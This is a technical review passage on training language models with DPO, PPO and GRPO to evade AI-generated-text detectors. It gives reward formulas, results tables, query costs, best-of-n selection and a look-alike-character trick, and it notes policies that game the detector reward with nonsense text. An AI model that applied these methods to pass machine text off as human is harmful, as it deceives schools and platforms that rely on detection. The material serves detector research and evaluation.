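Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that $y_w$ wins against $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

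$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in a supervised detector. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What is left contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Put the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and ask for the weights that make the observed preferences most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

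$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $g(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log probability of $y$. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so $g$ is 0 for both texts, the predicted preference is 50:50 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. Updates are strongest for pairs the policy ranks wrongly, and shrink towards zero for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting a model could degenerate.

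The attacker uses a detector only before DPO training, if at all, to choose the preferred output in each pair. The trained model's behavior therefore depends on where the pairs come from, and researchers have built them in two main ways.

### Pairs in which a detector picks the winner

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, built each preference pair from two texts written by the policy itself. Their main policy, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, wrote two continuations of the first eight tokens of each web page, and the one that the detector scored as more human became the preferred output. They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with the detector's score as the reward, but report only that it did much worse.

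For each detector, they trained three models with different values of $\beta$ and kept the one that evaded the detector best, provided its perplexity on human web text had risen by no more than 1 from the original 8.7. This perplexity measures how well the model still predicts human writing, so it helps detect damage to the model but gives little direct information about the text the model writes.

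| Detector trained against | AUROC before | AUROC after | Model's perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (OpenAI) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 9.0 |
| RoBERTa-base (OpenAI) | 0.78 | 0.53 | 8.9 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.32 | 9.0 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.7 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.47 | 9.5 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.61 | 9.5 |
| Originality | 0.99 | 0.62 | 9.7 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.74 | 9.3 |
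| Winston | 0.53 | 0.20 | 9.6 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.57 | 9.5 |

The last four are commercial products. Log rank and DetectLLM are zero-shot detectors that use each token's rank among the model's predictions instead of its probability. All the zero-shot detectors computed their scores with Llama-2 itself, which should have helped them.

The fall in Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.62 is the most informative result in the table, because that detector was nearly perfect before training. Winston and GPTZero already performed close to chance on text from the untouched model, so training had little detection to remove. Winston's AUROC of 0.20 is an overshoot that the formula allows. Reversing the sign of its scores would separate the two kinds of text much better than Winston did before training.

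The GPTZero figure is doubtful. In the comparison of detectors, the GPTZero-trained model has a perplexity of 9.5 and an AUROC of 0.57, the same as the untouched model. In the table on the effect of $\beta$, a GPTZero-trained model with the same perplexity has an AUROC of 0.16. Nicks and colleagues write in their discussion that two commercial detectors ended up with AUROCs below 0.5, which fits the 0.16. Both tables seem to list the same model, so one of the numbers is probably a mistake, and it is unclear from the paper whether the training had no effect on GPTZero or a very large one.

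The labels in these pairs don't record how far apart the two scores were, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same label as scores of 0.99 and 0.01. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the score as the reward, an output that scores 0.9 should beat one that scores 0.1 only 69% of the time, but in these pairs it always wins. Wang and colleagues show that such labels correspond roughly to a reward of $C$ times the score, where $C$ is very large.

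This makes the penalty weaker than the value of $\beta$ suggests. If the reward were a score between 0 and 1, at $\beta = 5$ the odds of one output against another could rise by at most a factor of $e^{0.2} = 1.22$, and the exact solution could lower an AUROC by at most 0.05. But Nicks and colleagues' model with $\beta = 5$ lowered the AUROC of RoBERTa-large by 0.13, from 0.84 to 0.71. The two-output example therefore shows the direction of $\beta$'s effect, but not how large the effect of a given value will be in a real run.

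#### How much data the attack needs

To find out how many queries an attacker needs, Nicks and colleagues trained five models against RoBERTa-large on between 1,000 and 100,000 pairs. Training on 5,000 pairs, which take 10,000 queries, was enough to lower AUROC meaningfully. That many queries would typically have cost less than $150 on the commercial detectors in the study. More pairs generally lowered AUROC further, while the model's perplexity on human text fluctuated without a steady trend.

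The trained model remained hard to detect in longer samples, even though it was trained on short texts. Increasing sample length from about 120 tokens to about 250 raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on the untouched model, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on the trained one. A larger policy was no harder to train. After training with the same settings, detection AUROC was 0.26 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.28 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

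#### Essays and creative writing

Most people don't use language models to continue web pages, so Nicks and colleagues also trained the chat version of Llama-2 to write essays. Before training, RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 0.83 on the model's essays. Training the model on pairs of its own essays lowered the AUROC to 0.26.

They then tried a less favourable set of pairs, in which ChatGPT had written both texts in answer to general instructions. The AUROC on Llama-2's essays still fell to 0.43. DPO can use these pairs because its loss needs only the probability that the policy gives to each text, regardless of who wrote it. An attacker could therefore use one set of scored pairs to train several models. The result was weaker than with Llama-2's own essays, but both the author and the type of text had changed, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

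The last test simulates a classroom setting. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, wrote stories from Reddit writing prompts, and the detector to evade was Originality, the strongest commercial detector in the earlier tests.

| Model | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.94 | 89% |
| After one round | 0.85 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 0.71 | 23% |

After the first round, Originality missed two thirds of the machine-written stories despite an AUROC of 0.85. The second round changed the AUROC more than the detection rate.

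For the first round, Nicks and colleagues used pairs of stories by GPT-4, which they chose because its stories covered a wide range of Originality scores. After that round, Zephyr could produce useful pairs itself, and they trained it again on those. This change illustrates the limit that Gu and colleagues describe. When a detector catches nearly everything a model writes, the model's outputs differ too little in score to teach it much, so useful pairs have to come from another source.

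#### Repetitions, and the same method in reverse

Rivera Soto and colleagues repeated the method on Reddit comments with three newer models from the Mistral and Qwen families. Fast-DetectGPT was already weak on these comments, and training against it lowered its average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. This again overshot chance (0.5), and the score ended as far below chance as it had started above it.

They also trained against a style detector, which compares a text with 100 known samples from the unmodified model. This failed, as the detector's AUROC only fell from 0.97 to 0.96. They attribute the failure to human writing having no single style. A model that learns only to look less like a machine has no particular person's habits to move towards, so it keeps its own.

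Gu and colleagues included a version of the attack as a baseline, and it mostly failed. Between 0% and 31% of its outputs passed as human against RoBERTa detectors that they had fine-tuned for each type of text, and at most 8% did against Binoculars. The test was harder in one respect, since the RoBERTa detectors were about 99% accurate on unaltered text. The task was also different, because the policy rewrote existing texts. The policy had only half a billion parameters, though Gu and colleagues say that larger versions did even worse. Papers that propose a rival method seldom tune their baselines much, but the result does show that preference pairs and a DPO loss are not enough by themselves.

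DPO can also make a model easier to detect. In *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) reversed the preference so that a provider could recognise its own model's output. They had Llama-3 8B write five answers to each prompt, gave each answer a combined score for how detectable it was to the OpenAI detector and how well it did the task, and paired the best answer with the worst. On essays, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.993, and its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 10.5% to 84.5%. A few thousand pairs produced most of the gain.

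DPO trains the generator towards whichever score was used to rank the pairs, and has no inherent tendency towards human writing. Saito and colleagues also found that their gains were largely specific to the detector used in training, and that training for detectability alone made the answers worse.

### Pairs of human and machine text

In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained models without a detector. They gave a model the title of a real BBC article, had it write an article, and paired the two texts, with the human one as the preferred output. Llama 3.1 8B trained on 7,394 of these pairs and Gemma 2 2B on 7,246. The researchers did the same with the titles and abstracts of scientific papers.

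They measured detection by macro F1, the average of a detector's F1 scores on human and on machine text. F1 combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector that gives everything the same label gets 0.33. These are the results on news after one round of training on randomly chosen pairs:

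| Detector | Llama before | Llama after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RADAR | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Binoculars | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| SVM on grammatical features | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa trained on this data | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The drops are large for Llama. Binoculars went from nearly perfect detection to giving almost every text the same label. RoBERTa fell to about chance level, even though Pedrotti and colleagues had trained it on these same articles and on the original Llama's versions of them.

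Most of the drops for Gemma are small. Binoculars had no room to drop because it was already failing on Gemma's text before training, but RoBERTa detected the original Gemma's text perfectly and still scored 0.99 afterward. On scientific abstracts, the effects were generally weaker for both models. RoBERTa again stayed at 0.99 or above after one round of training on random pairs, and RADAR was of no use even on the original models' text.

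RADAR held up best on Llama's news articles. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 93% of them before DPO training and 62% after. LLM-DetectAIve fell from 31% to almost zero, and MAGE caught only 5% even before the training. Pedrotti and colleagues suggest that RADAR's own training against a paraphraser also prepared it for their models, but they didn't test this explanation.

#### Choosing pairs by their grammar

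Pedrotti and colleagues expected detectors to rely on a few features of writing, such as sentence length or variety of vocabulary. To test this, they trained the SVM, a simple classifier, on more than a hundred such features and took the ten it relied on most. They then built a second training set from the pairs in which the human and machine texts differed most on those ten.

Llama models trained on these pairs moved closer to human writing on several of the chosen features, but they evaded most detectors less well than models trained on random pairs. The exception was RADAR, whose detection rate fell to 32%. When the researchers removed the ten features from the SVM, its accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point, so the remaining features carried nearly the same information. Training on random pairs probably works better because it shifts many features at once.

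By the same measurements, Llama's text may not have become more human. Pedrotti and colleagues report how far the distributions of 18 features in machine articles are from those in human articles. Training on random pairs moved Llama closer to human writing on five features and further away on 13. For word length, the distance more than doubled. In a statistical test on all the features together, Llama's text was just as distinct from human text after this training as before.

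Gemma, by contrast, was closer to human writing on 15 of the 18 features after training on the selected pairs, but the detectors performed almost as well as before. In this experiment, then, the model that became more humanlike was not the one that evaded the detectors. Llama seems to have evaded them mainly because it no longer wrote like the models they were trained to detect.

#### What human readers noticed

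Pedrotti and colleagues also showed people a human article next to a machine one and asked which one an AI wrote. Five raters judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority vote counted as the answer. For these tests, they used the models trained on the selected pairs.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 52% | 70% |
| Gemma | 79% | 65% |

Llama's articles became easier for people to spot but harder for detectors, while Gemma's became harder for people. Pedrotti and colleagues describe the raters' performance as largely unchanged, because most raters were right between 40% and 60% of the time and agreed with each other barely more than chance would produce. They take the lack of change as a sign that the text stayed coherent. But with 100 pairs per model, changes of 18 and 14 points are larger than chance alone would usually produce. The low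 agreement is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures, but it doesn't show that performance stayed the same.

### Why the two kinds of pair teach different things

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two texts in a pair, so whatever they share cancels out. When one model writes both texts for the same prompt, they share almost everything, including vocabulary, paragraph structure and level of detail. The remaining differences are variation between samples, and the detector's preference depends only on the part of that variation that affects its score. Training therefore changes the features that affect the score and little else, which may be why perplexity rose so little in Nicks and colleagues' experiments.

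It also explains the failure against the style detector. A habit that runs through everything a model writes appears in both the preferred and the rejected text, so the loss doesn't train the model to drop it. Better labels would not help, because the pair contains no example of writing without the habit.

Pairs of human and machine articles capture every difference between the two sources, so training on them can change habits that all of a model's outputs share. But some of these differences have nothing to do with style. One BBC article in the data reports that the rugby player Iain Henderson tore his hamstring on a Friday against Edinburgh. Llama had only the headline, which says that he might miss the rest of the season, and it invented a knee injury during rugby training. After preference training, it invented a different knee injury, in a match against Leinster. The human text is full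 of facts that the model cannot know, so training the model to prefer it rewards specific detail whether or not the detail is true.

Training on such pairs in effect builds a classifier into the policy. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has to be higher for human texts than for machine texts, the reverse of a detector's score. DetectAnyLLM (Fu et al.) uses the same derivation, with the machine text as the winner, to train a detector's scoring model.

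A model can learn to distinguish human text from machine text without learning to write human text. The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two texts' log probabilities widens, even if both texts become less probable. If the log probability of the human article falls by 5 and that of the machine article by 20, the gap grows by 15 and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may resemble neither. This would fit the results for Llama, whose articles stopped looking like the old Llama's to the detectors but didn't look more human on most of the measured features.

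The risk is greater when the reference model would hardly ever produce the preferred text. When the pairs come from another source, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model to imitate the preferred texts. Gu and colleagues do this with human text, then use a mixture of the two kinds of pair, in which a human text is preferred to a rewrite by their own model that the detector has caught. Against RoBERTa, 73% of Reuters articles passed as human with this method, compared with 61% when the rejected texts were rewrites that had already evaded the detector and so were poor examples of what to avoid.

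The pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, so they gradually stop matching what the model writes. Nicks and colleagues ran a second round on new pairs, which helped against Originality. Pedrotti and colleagues' second round, with fewer pairs, had little further effect for Llama on news, and RADAR's score even recovered from 0.79 to 0.87. To get feedback on the policy's current outputs, an attacker has to keep the detector running during training and score new outputs at every step.

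## Training against a live detector with PPO and GRPO

Training against a live detector runs in a loop. The policy generates outputs for a batch of inputs, the detector scores them, an update makes the better-scoring outputs more probable, and the updated policy generates the next batch. The attacker doesn't need human text or prepared pairs.

The attacker can't simply follow the detector's gradient back into the policy, because sampling a token is a discrete choice and has no gradient. Reinforcement learning needs only the score of the finished text. In its basic form, it moves the policy's weights in the direction

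$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the advantage $A(x,y)$ is the output's reward minus the reward one would expect for that input. Outputs that beat the expectation become more probable, and outputs that fall short become less probable.

Without this subtraction, an output that the detector rated 90% likely to be machine-made would still get a reward of 0.1, and the update would push its probability up. Over enough samples these pushes cancel out, because probabilities must add up to 1, but with only a few samples per input they add a lot of noise. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

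### PPO's clip and its value network

Detector scores cost time or money, so it pays to take several update steps from one scored batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the batch. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO, which they introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), to keep such steps small. For each token, PPO compares the probability under the current policy with the probability under the policy that wrote the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

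$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the updates so far have raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. If the advantage is +1, the two candidates are 1.3 and 1.2, and the minimum is the clipped 1.2. Raising the probability further would not increase the objective, so the update has no incentive to do so. If the advantage is −1, the candidates are −1.3 and −1.2, and the minimum is the unclipped −1.3, so the update can still lower the probability.

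The clip limits how much the model changes from one batch to the next, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty, because small changes compound. Ten batches that each raise a probability by 20% multiply it by more than six. The KL penalty measures the model's distance from a fixed reference model. In PPO training of language models, programmers usually subtract this penalty from the reward.

The expected reward comes from a second network, the value network. It reads the input and the text so far and predicts the final reward. If $V_t$ is its prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward that arrives with that token, the usual estimate of the advantage is

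$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

This is generalized advantage estimation, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a standard part of PPO in practice. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the final reward minus $V_t$. With $\lambda = 0$, each token gets only the change in predicted reward that it caused. PPO can therefore penalize particular words in a text that otherwise reads as human. For example, if the predicted reward drops from 0.40 to 0.05 when the policy writes "As an AI language model", those tokens get a negative advantage.

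This works only if the value network predicts well. It learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from the actual rewards (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024). A detector scores only finished text, so every token except the last has a reward of zero, apart from any KL penalty. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this makes a value network hard to train. The network also takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is often another copy of the language model.

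### GRPO's comparison within a group

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO drops the value network. The policy writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, and their average reward serves as the expected reward. The advantage of output $i$, with reward $R_i$, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

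and the objective keeps PPO's clip:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. The KL penalty is now a separate term in the objective, which is the standard arrangement for GRPO according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

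Suppose the policy rewrites one machine-written paragraph four times, and each rewrite's reward is 1 minus the detector's probability that it is AI-written. The four rewards have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

| Rewrite | AI-probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.35 | −1.30 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.56 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
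| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.30 |

The update makes every token of D more probable and every token of A less probable. Unlike PPO with a good value network, GRPO can't identify which words in D fooled the detector. It relies on averaging over many groups, since helpful words appear more often in the rewrites that earn higher rewards.

All four rewrites start from the same paragraph, so the comparison allows for how hard that paragraph is to disguise. The policy can also learn without fooling the detector. If the AI-probabilities were 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.92, the detector would flag all four rewrites, but the advantages would be the same as in the table because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smaller spread. But this division also amplifies differences that are only noise. If all four scores were identical, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from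 the group. With yes-or-no labels, this happens whenever the detector flags the whole group.

The same arithmetic applies once the policy has learned to evade the detector. Rewrites with AI-probabilities of 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 all pass as human, but their advantages also range from −1.30 to 1.30. Comparing rewrites within a group therefore does nothing to stop the policy from pushing AI-probabilities below the level of human text.

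GRPO has several versions. Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division by the standard deviation and the division by output length, according to *DRA-GRPO* (2025). *AgentMath* (2025) keeps the standard deviation but omits the KL penalty to let the policy explore more freely. Omitting the penalty is riskier in evasion training, where a detector may give nonsense a high reward, than in mathematics, where the reward can depend on whether the answer is right.

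### Early experiments, in 2023

In *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?*, Kumarage, Sheth and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed in front of the ordinary prompt, and left the language model's weights unchanged. The vectors sit where word embeddings would be but don't have to correspond to words, so training can adjust them continuously. The reward was based on the probability the detector gave that the text was human-written, with a KL penalty for drifting from the model's output distribution without the soft prompt.

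They trained soft prompts for four models, from the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on news, essays and creative writing. The detectors were DetectGPT and OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier, which they had retrained on text from each model. The soft prompts lowered the RoBERTa detector's F1 score on machine text from 0.90–0.99 to 0.52–0.55, while paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered it only to 0.80–0.86.

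If the test has equal numbers of human and machine texts and the detector flags no human texts, an F1 score of 0.53 means that the detector still catches about 36% of the machine texts, down from over 90%. Under these conditions, F1 equals $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of machine texts it catches.

DetectGPT's F1 fell from 0.73–0.93 to 0.55–0.64. It fell most on OPT's text, which DetectGPT had been best at detecting. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that a detector that performs poorly at first also gives a poor reward, so a soft prompt trained on that reward learns less.

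A soft prompt made for one model doesn't work on another, because each model has its own embedding space. Kumarage and colleagues trained a small network to convert the prompt's vectors from one model's space to the other's, again using PPO and the detector's reward, but with fewer iterations than training from scratch. With the converted prompts, the RoBERTa detector's F1 scores were between 0.54 and 0.61, almost as low as with prompts trained directly on the target model.

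The text stayed close to what the models normally write. For LLaMA's news articles, perplexity under GPT-2 XL changed by 2.5, compared with 8.1 for DIPPER. Kumarage and colleagues credit the KL penalty, though training only a few vectors also limits how far the policy can change. When they replaced the vectors with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside the network, the model evaded detection slightly better.

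Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2023), in *How well can machine-generated texts be identified*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and three GPT-Neo models on tweets from early 2020. They trained a BERT classifier to recognise each model's tweets, then used that classifier's output as the reward for training the model further.

Schneider and colleagues almost certainly used PPO, although they never name it. They divide the training into rollout, evaluation and optimisation, citing the software library TRL. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* outlines PPO in the same three steps. In the journal version, *Detection avoidance techniques for large language models* (2025), they add that they did not change the library's predefined optimisation algorithm.

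The policy soon learned to get nonsensical tweets past the classifier, such as "Something for Administrator930 Macy's Displays! RIP Family Members". Schneider and colleagues read the training logs and wrote a rule against each trick they found, such as too many special characters or emojis, repeated words, poor grammar, or a batch in which many tweets start with the same word. If a tweet broke any rule, the worst penalty replaced the detector's reward. Setting the grammar standard too high could stop training altogether, because the policy then hardly ever earned a positive reward.

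After training, F1 on tweets fell from 0.93–0.95 to 0.004–0.146. By the same formula as before, the detectors caught 0.2% to 8% of the tweets. In a second test on news text, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.17. The largest model had the lowest score, but Schneider and colleagues had relaxed the grammar rule for it and acknowledge that its language was worse.

The abstract gives the result as a detection accuracy of 0.15 or less, but the paper's table contains F1 scores. A detector that labels everything human has an F1 of zero but, with equal numbers of human and machine texts, an accuracy of 50%. The test was also easy for the attacker, because each policy only had to evade the classifier it had trained against and could write about anything, whereas a paraphraser has to keep to a given text.

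### AuthorMist: one rewriter for each detector

By 2025, researchers had turned to GRPO and to models that rewrite existing text. David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to paraphrase machine text, with the reward

$$R(x,y) = 1 - P_{\text{detector}}(y).$$

David and Gervais trained six rewriters, each against a different detector. Four of the detectors were commercial services that they could query but not inspect. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it corresponds to the fourth column of the worked example above.

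The training texts were 10,000 scientific abstracts paraphrased by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. The test used 300 human texts from a news dataset and machine paraphrases of them. For comparison, David and Gervais trained a seventh rewriter on the same abstracts by supervised fine-tuning, without a detector. The table below shows each GRPO rewriter's attack success rate (the share of machine texts that passed as human) on the detector it was trained against.

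| Detector | Before rewriting | Supervised rewriter | GRPO rewriter | AUROC before | AUROC after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4% | 82% | 92% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Originality | 0% | 18% | 94% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Sapling | 2% | 58% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Winston | 33% | 89% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| HelloSimpleAI | 50% | 81% | 98% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI) | 100% | 61% | 96% | 0.62 | 0.77 |

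Detector feedback raised the success rate most against Originality, from 18% for the supervised rewriter to 94% for the GRPO rewriter. Against GPTZero and Winston, supervised training alone accounted for most of the GRPO rewriter's success.

OpenAI's detector already missed every text before rewriting. The supervised rewriter made the texts easier for it to catch, and the GRPO rewriter mostly reversed this effect. The detector's AUROC on the GRPO rewrites is 0.77, still higher than the 0.62 on the original texts.

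#### High success with an AUROC of 0.80

Against Originality, the rewriter had a 94% success rate, pushing the AI scores of most machine texts below the decision threshold. The AUROC was still 0.80, meaning that the detector scored the machine text higher than the human text in four out of five pairs.

By the same reasoning as the total variation bound, an AUROC of 0.80 means that at some threshold the detector's detection rate for machine texts is at least 37 percentage points above its false positive rate. At the threshold used in the test, the gap was at most 6 points, so Originality's scores still held useful information that was lost at that threshold.

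A school might not be able to use that information, because the better threshold might wrongly flag far too many human texts. David and Gervais don't report detection rates at a fixed, low false positive rate. With Sapling and HelloSimpleAI, however, no lower threshold would help much, because after the training those detectors rate the rewritten text as more human than real human text in about nine out of ten pairs.

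#### Eight tries for each text

When AuthorMist rewrites a text, it produces eight candidates and keeps the one with the lowest average detector score. The success rates in the table therefore measure the combined effect of training and selection.

Selection alone can greatly raise the success rate. If each candidate had a 30% chance of passing, and the chances were independent, at least one of eight would pass with probability $1 - 0.7^8 = 0.94$, which matches the success rate against Originality. Candidates for the same text are not independent, since a text that is hard to disguise is hard on every try, so the real single-try rate is probably higher than 30%. David and Gervais don't report that rate or make clear whether the supervised rewriter also had eight tries, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 18% and 94% is due to GRPO. Selection also requires the attacker to keep querying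 detectors after training.

Ranganath and Ramesh later tested an AuthorMist rewriter with one try per text. At a 1% false positive rate, four detectors caught an average of 20% of its output and 28% of an untrained model's paraphrases. This is a small improvement, but the rewriter was apparently the one trained against Originality, which was not among the four detectors. The single-try rate against the detector used in training is still unknown.

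### StealthRL: two detectors and one try

StealthRL avoids the selection problem, since its policy rewrites each text once. Ranganath and Ramesh trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 through LoRA, and combined two detectors in the reward:

$$R(x,y) = a\Big(1 - \sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)\Big) + b\,\mathrm{sim}(x,y).$$

Here $p_k$ is the AI-probability from detector $k$, $w_k$ is that detector's weight, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between vector representations of the original and the rewrite. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance between evasion and similarity, and Ranganath and Ramesh made evasion count for much more. Their detectors were OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier and Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT's score has no upper limit, so a few extreme scores could have dominated the reward. To prevent this, they first mapped the score to the range from 0 to 1.

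The policy was tested on 14,656 machine texts. The table shows the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, with thresholds set on 15,310 human texts. For "best of four", an untrained model wrote four paraphrases and the attacker kept the one with the lowest RoBERTa score, provided it was similar enough to the original.

| Detector | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | Best of four | StealthRL |
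|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (OpenAI) | 0.203 | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.388 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.002 |
| Mean of four detectors | 0.450 | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.024 |

The mean includes Binoculars and the MAGE classifier, neither of which was used in training. This comparison shows the effect of training more clearly than the AuthorMist tests do. Even on the RoBERTa detector used for selection, the best of four paraphrases from the untrained model was detected 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a single output from the trained policy. Giving StealthRL eight tries barely helped because almost all of its outputs already evaded detection.

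The fall in the mean from 0.450 to 0.024 is less impressive than it looks, because three of the four detectors were weak from the start. Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars on two GPT-2 models, which are much smaller and older than the 7-billion-parameter models Hans and colleagues used, and this version caught only 37% of unaltered machine text. The MAGE classifier, the only strong detector, provides better evidence, since its detection rate fell from 84% to 9%.

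Replacing some letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets achieved a similar mean, 0.034, without any training. Like the stray space before a comma, this substitution is easy to undo, but the result shows that defeating these detectors took little effort.

StealthRL also overshot, lowering Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC to 0.089. Ranganath and Ramesh describe this as close to random chance, but it is far below the chance level of 0.5. Reversing the sign of the detector's scores would give 0.911, much better than its 0.661 on unaltered text. The AUROC fell this far because the policy had learned to choose improbable words, which raised the text's average perplexity under GPT-2 from 27 to 149. Many of the rewrites also lost part of the original meaning.

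The tested policy may not be typical of what this reward produces. In a smaller trial used to choose the reward's constants, the winning combination produced text with a perplexity of 32, and three detectors caught 5% of it on average. A change of test texts alone seems unlikely to explain the jump to 149. Ranganath and Ramesh repeated the main test with new random seeds and got nearly identical results, but they used the same trained policy each time. The repeats show that this policy's outputs are consistent, but they don't show whether another training run would produce a similar policy.

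### DPO, PPO and GRPO compared

| | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pairs of texts, from any source | Inputs only | Inputs only |
| Who writes the scored texts | Any model or person | The current policy | The current policy |
| Detector queries | Two per pair, or none for human–machine pairs | One per output, throughout training | One per output, with a whole group for each input |
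| Uses the size of score differences | No, in its usual form | Yes | Yes, relative to the group |
| Extra network to train | None | Value network | None |

DPO needs by far the fewest detector queries. Nicks and colleagues needed only 10,000 for a meaningful effect, and an attacker can reuse the scored pairs. StealthRL's training produced eight rewrites of each of 10,000 texts, three times over, for a total of 240,000 rewrites, each scored by both detectors. At Nicks and colleagues' upper price of about $150 per 10,000 queries, scoring them all with one such service would cost about $3,600, and a second training run would cost the same again.

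Ranganath and Ramesh avoided this cost because their detectors were open models on their own machines. David and Gervais used commercial services and had to deal with rate limits and interruptions. A detector's operator is also more likely to notice online training than the collection of DPO pairs, because GRPO submits several rewrites of the same passage at nearly the same time, thousands of times over. But online training keeps giving the policy feedback on its latest outputs.

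There is little evidence on stability. Nicks and colleagues chose DPO partly because PPO has many settings and is often unstable. Schneider and colleagues similarly found that training took a lot of computing power and tuning, and became harder with larger models. GRPO removes the value network, which is one source of these problems, but it still depends on a reward that the policy can exploit. Models trained with DPO can exploit a detector too. With a weak KL penalty, the model that Nicks and colleagues trained against GPTZero wrote a nonsensical passage about lost British battalions and Zener cards.

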